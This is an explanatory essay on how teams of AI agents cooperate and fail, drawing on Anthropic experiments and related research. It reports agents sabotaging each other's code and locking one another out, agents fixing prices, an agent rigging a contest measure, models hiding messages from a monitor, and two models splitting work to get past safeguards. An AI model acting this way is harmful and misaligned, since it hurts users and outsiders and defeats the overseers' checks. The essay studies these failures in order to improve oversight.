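The researchers also had agents write consulting proposals, some for clients with ethically troubling requests, such as help evading sanctions. Teams using Opus 4.1 scored clearly lower on ethics than a single agent, but adding an independent ethics lead raised their scores above the single agent's. Most of the other models had smaller gaps between teams and single agents. Naming a safety lead is therefore a sensible precaution, but nobody can predict from a single agent's behaviour how much a team will need one. All the models in the study came from Anthropic.

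### A group that misses the decisive fact

A team can also fail because its members never combine what they know. Suppose four agents are choosing between two job candidates. All four know the same three strengths of candidate A, and each knows a different strength of candidate B. Every agent sees three reasons to choose A and one to choose B, but together they have four reasons to choose B.

Anthropic tested groups of four agents on problems like this (*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, 2026). Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time, compared with only 17–36% for groups using other models. A coin toss would have been right half the time, and a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Human groups make the same mistake. They tend to discuss what everyone already knows, and members who know something else either keep quiet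 or give up once the others seem to agree.

These results partly support the prediction that miscoordination will fade as models improve. The most capable model shared information far better, but in the sepsis task the most capable model had the biggest gap between team and single-agent performance. Hayler and colleagues also found that greater capability did not reliably help models coordinate with strangers.

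### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" to cover social dilemmas as well as lawsuits and wars. Anthropic created a small conflict by asking three copies of the same model to rewrite one program on a shared server. It instructed each copy to use a different programming language, and none had information about the others at first. Anthropic based the experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use.

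With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model, for four hours each time. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce. In most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either one agent locked the others out or they never reached a settlement. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models ended within two hours. In many of the truces, the agents apologised, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to step in.

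The newest model therefore had the best outcomes, which counts against the idea that conflict necessarily gets worse as agents become more capable. But the number of truces doesn't show what happened before them. In some runs with the Mythos models, one agent won by force and only later reversed its action and negotiated. On a server that people depended on, that action might have done damage before the agent reversed it.

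Each agent followed a reasonable instruction from its user, but so single-mindedly that all three users were worse off than if the agents had stopped to ask. Hammond and colleagues argue more generally that agents can serve their users faithfully and still cause a disaster together.

### Identical choices and a shared queue

Copies of a model tend to make similar choices. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of a software project the same name. This similarity helps in the lever game, where two strangers win by choosing the same lever, but it causes trouble when agents need to choose differently.

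Suppose ten agents each choose one of ten time slots, and each slot can handle one job. If they all reason alike and pick the first slot, only one job gets done. If they choose at random, an average of $10\,(1-0.9^{10})\approx6.5$ jobs get done.

Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents quickly flooded it with repeated requests. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Each agent had a reason to ask more often, so this was a conflict over a shared resource, and the agents' similarity made it worse. A mixture of models with different instructions would probably behave less uniformly. Anthropic suggests giving agents a forum where they can agree on rules, though it found that whether this works depends on the model and its instructions.

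### Agents that match prices

Collusion is cooperation at somebody else's expense. Suppose two shops buy a product for £10, sell it for £14 and split 100 customers evenly. Each earns $50\times4=200$ pounds. If one cuts its price to £13.99 and takes all the customers, it earns £399. This incentive normally pushes prices down toward cost. But if the other shop matches the cut immediately, the first shop earns only $50\times3.99=199.50$ pounds. Neither shop has any reason to cut its price, even if the two have never communicated.

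Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a similar market and told each to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no direct way to communicate, they used a public price list to match each other's prices to the penny.

Matching prices don't prove collusion, because competition would also lead sellers with identical costs to charge the same price. But a competitive price would be close to cost. Hammond and colleagues cite evidence of higher profits at German petrol stations, many of which adopted pricing algorithms from 2017. Adoption raised margins by 9% in markets with competing stations, and by 28% in markets with exactly two stations. These algorithms were much simpler than today's agents, and customers could pay more even if the owners did not intend to collude.

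### The case for better cooperation

Dafoe and colleagues argue that cooperation research deserves a place alongside safety research, because problems from traffic to pandemics persist when people fail to achieve gains they could share. They hypothesize that large, widespread increases in cooperative skill tend to make people better off overall.

They reason that cooperation by definition benefits those who take part, while harm to outsiders is a side effect. If most people gain the skill, the benefits should usually outweigh that harm. The shop example shows how much this depends on the skill being widely shared. At a price of £14, the two shops together gain £400 compared with selling at cost, and their customers lose the same £400. If the high price also discourages some people from buying, customers lose more than the shops gain. Customers might get the price down again, but only if they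 had agents that could bargain as a group. Hammond and colleagues warn that people with stronger or more numerous agents may be able to exploit those with weaker ones.

Dafoe and colleagues also argue that gains in cooperative skill add up, while gains in the ability to coerce others tend to cancel out, much as two chess players who train equally hard gain no advantage over each other. They admit that this argument works best for coercion that only moves wealth from one party to another, and they rely on deterrence for destructive abilities. Deterrence failed at first in Anthropic's server experiment, where three equally capable agents damaged each other's work before most of the newer models made peace.

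Dafoe and colleagues argue from history that larger cooperative groups have tended to outcompete smaller, rivalrous ones, from the first multicellular organisms to modern states. This is good evidence that cooperation makes groups successful, but weaker evidence that their success benefits everyone. They acknowledge that greater unity within one country can endanger its rivals.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) adds a more direct safety argument, that cooperating AI systems could restrain one that seeks power. The Cooperative AI Foundation, in *Updates in Cooperative AI*, argues that agents will spread because they give their users a competitive advantage, and that people underestimate the risks of interactions between agents. This is a strong reason to study those interactions, but it doesn't show that making agents better at cooperating will reduce the risks.

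### Skills with two uses

An agent that understands what others want can help them or find their weaknesses. Binding commitments make both promises and threats more believable. Dafoe and colleagues raise these objections themselves, along with the danger that a cooperating group will exclude others. Cooperation between models can also defeat safeguards. Hammond and colleagues describe research in which single models produced a certain kind of unsafe code less than 3% of the time, while a capable model and a less restricted one that split the work produced it 43% of the time.

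Dafoe and colleagues suggest looking for skills that help cooperation more than coercion. One candidate is communicating through non-binding messages, because an agent can ignore messages that don't benefit it. Such messages doubled mutual cooperation when people played repeated games with the program S#. But in Anthropic's market, the same kind of communication led to price-fixing within three rounds. A seller could have ignored the messages, but customers had no such protection because they weren't part of the conversation. Whether this skill does good therefore depends heavily on who is left out.

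Another candidate is a contract that binds every party, rather than a commitment that one side makes alone. This seems more promising as a defence against threats, since the other side has to agree. But it would not protect outsiders either, because a price-fixing agreement is also such a contract.

### When trust replaces checking

Many plans for keeping advanced AI safe rely on one system to check another. Hammond and colleagues point out that these plans fail if the two systems collude. In an older experiment they describe, models tried to hide messages in ordinary text while an equally capable model watched. GPT-4 got its messages through undetected 26% of the time, and GPT-3.5 18% of the time.

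Checks can also fail without collusion. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of serious faults. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same fault only 1% of the time. If they are copies of one model and overlook the same things, the figure stays at 10%. Anthropic's experiments with similar agents suggest this is a realistic worry.

Making agents more suspicious would not solve the problem. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent chose routes and made similar decisions based on reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% accuracy as the lies became more frequent, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. A more suspicious agent would do better in this test but might do worse in the group decisions, where it needed to believe a single member who disagreed with the rest. Agents need to judge when trust is justified. Reputations, courts and peer review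 help people do this, but Anthropic notes that agents have no equivalent yet.

Some researchers reply that developers can prevent collusion by restricting how agents communicate and by giving them different designs, training data and goals. Using different models is a good way to reduce shared blind spots. Restricting private communication is less reliable, since Anthropic's sellers matched prices using only public information. Hammond and colleagues say very few studies have tested how well the main oversight schemes resist collusion, so the size of this danger is largely unknown.

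Cooperating AIs may similarly fail to restrain a dangerous one. In the sepsis teams, many agents ignored a harmful fault they had seen, even though no agent was trying to hide it. A group like that is unlikely to stop a member that conceals what it is doing. The success of the safety lead suggests that agents can check each other better when one has clear authority to act.

### Whether companies will solve the problem anyway

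One might argue that safety researchers don't need to work on coordination, because customers won't pay for agents that get in each other's way. Hammond and colleagues partly agree. They expect companies to develop ways for agents to communicate, because these make agents more useful.

Some of Anthropic's results support this view. Groups of up to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 code changes, but most never became part of the game. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, mainly by keeping to separate files. Sonnet 5 also got most of its changes accepted, but with agents sharing files. The games were bad with every model, but the teamwork had clearly improved. Pairs of coding agents also did better on CooperBench during 2026, though partly because of better tools.

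Teamwork between agents already has some commercial value. Anthropic asked 45 agents with a shared forum to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Using Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens, while agents working independently found 21 with 6.5 million. This comparison favours the team, because about half of the flaws it found were in code the independent agents had not been told to search. In the code that both searched, they used a similar number of tokens per flaw. But the two methods found only 12 flaws in common, so both companies and attackers would have good reason to use both methods.

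Commercial pressure works best when the customer notices the failure and is harmed by it. A software company can see that two agents' changes don't fit together and switch to a better product. It has less reason to notice that its recommendation system spreads misinformation, and a seller has a reason not to check whether its pricing agent colludes. Hammond and colleagues therefore expect companies to invest too little in reporting incidents and monitoring agents. Waymo is an intermediate case. It had strong commercial reasons to make its cars understand the police, but the cars still had the problem on public roads, and regulators intervened before the company had fixed it.

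This suggests that publicly funded research should concentrate on failures that harm outsiders, and on interactions between agents from different companies, since no company can test every combination. Ordinary teamwork between one company's agents will probably improve without much help.

### How to judge a reported improvement

A group score can rise even when some of the people the agents serve end up worse off, as happened in MAMUBench. Anyone assessing a new method should therefore ask for each user's results, and for the worst runs as well as the average.

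The next step is to look for people who are affected but have no agent in the group, such as customers in a market or pedestrians and police officers on a road. If the researchers measured only the agents' rewards, an improvement might come entirely from taking money from these people or shifting risk to them. Adding their gains and losses to the score would reveal this. When agents are supposed to compete, the useful comparison is with the outcome under competition.

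It also matters whether people can see what the group is doing and change it. In several runs of the server experiment, Mythos 5 agents settled their dispute by holding a contest to see which programming language performed best. The agent using Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own side, and it won. The other two then gave up on what their users had asked for. Those two users lost without having any say, and the choice of measure may have been unfair to them. The contest would still count as a success under a simple score for cooperation, because it stopped the fighting. In some truces, agents stopped, explained the conflict and asked for a human, which left the decision with the people who had given the instructions.

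Hammond and colleagues recommend giving agents verifiable identities and making their actions reversible. This would help people trace and reverse a harmful decision, though reversal is little use for a missed sepsis case. Legal responsibility may also be unclear when several agents cause harm together, so the people deploying them should settle it in advance.

Designers can test oversight by planting a serious fault in a team's work, or by giving one member harmful instructions in a safe environment. They can count how often another agent reports the problem to a person, and measure how long that person takes to stop the whole team. A change that raises the team's score but makes these reports rarer has made the team harder to control.
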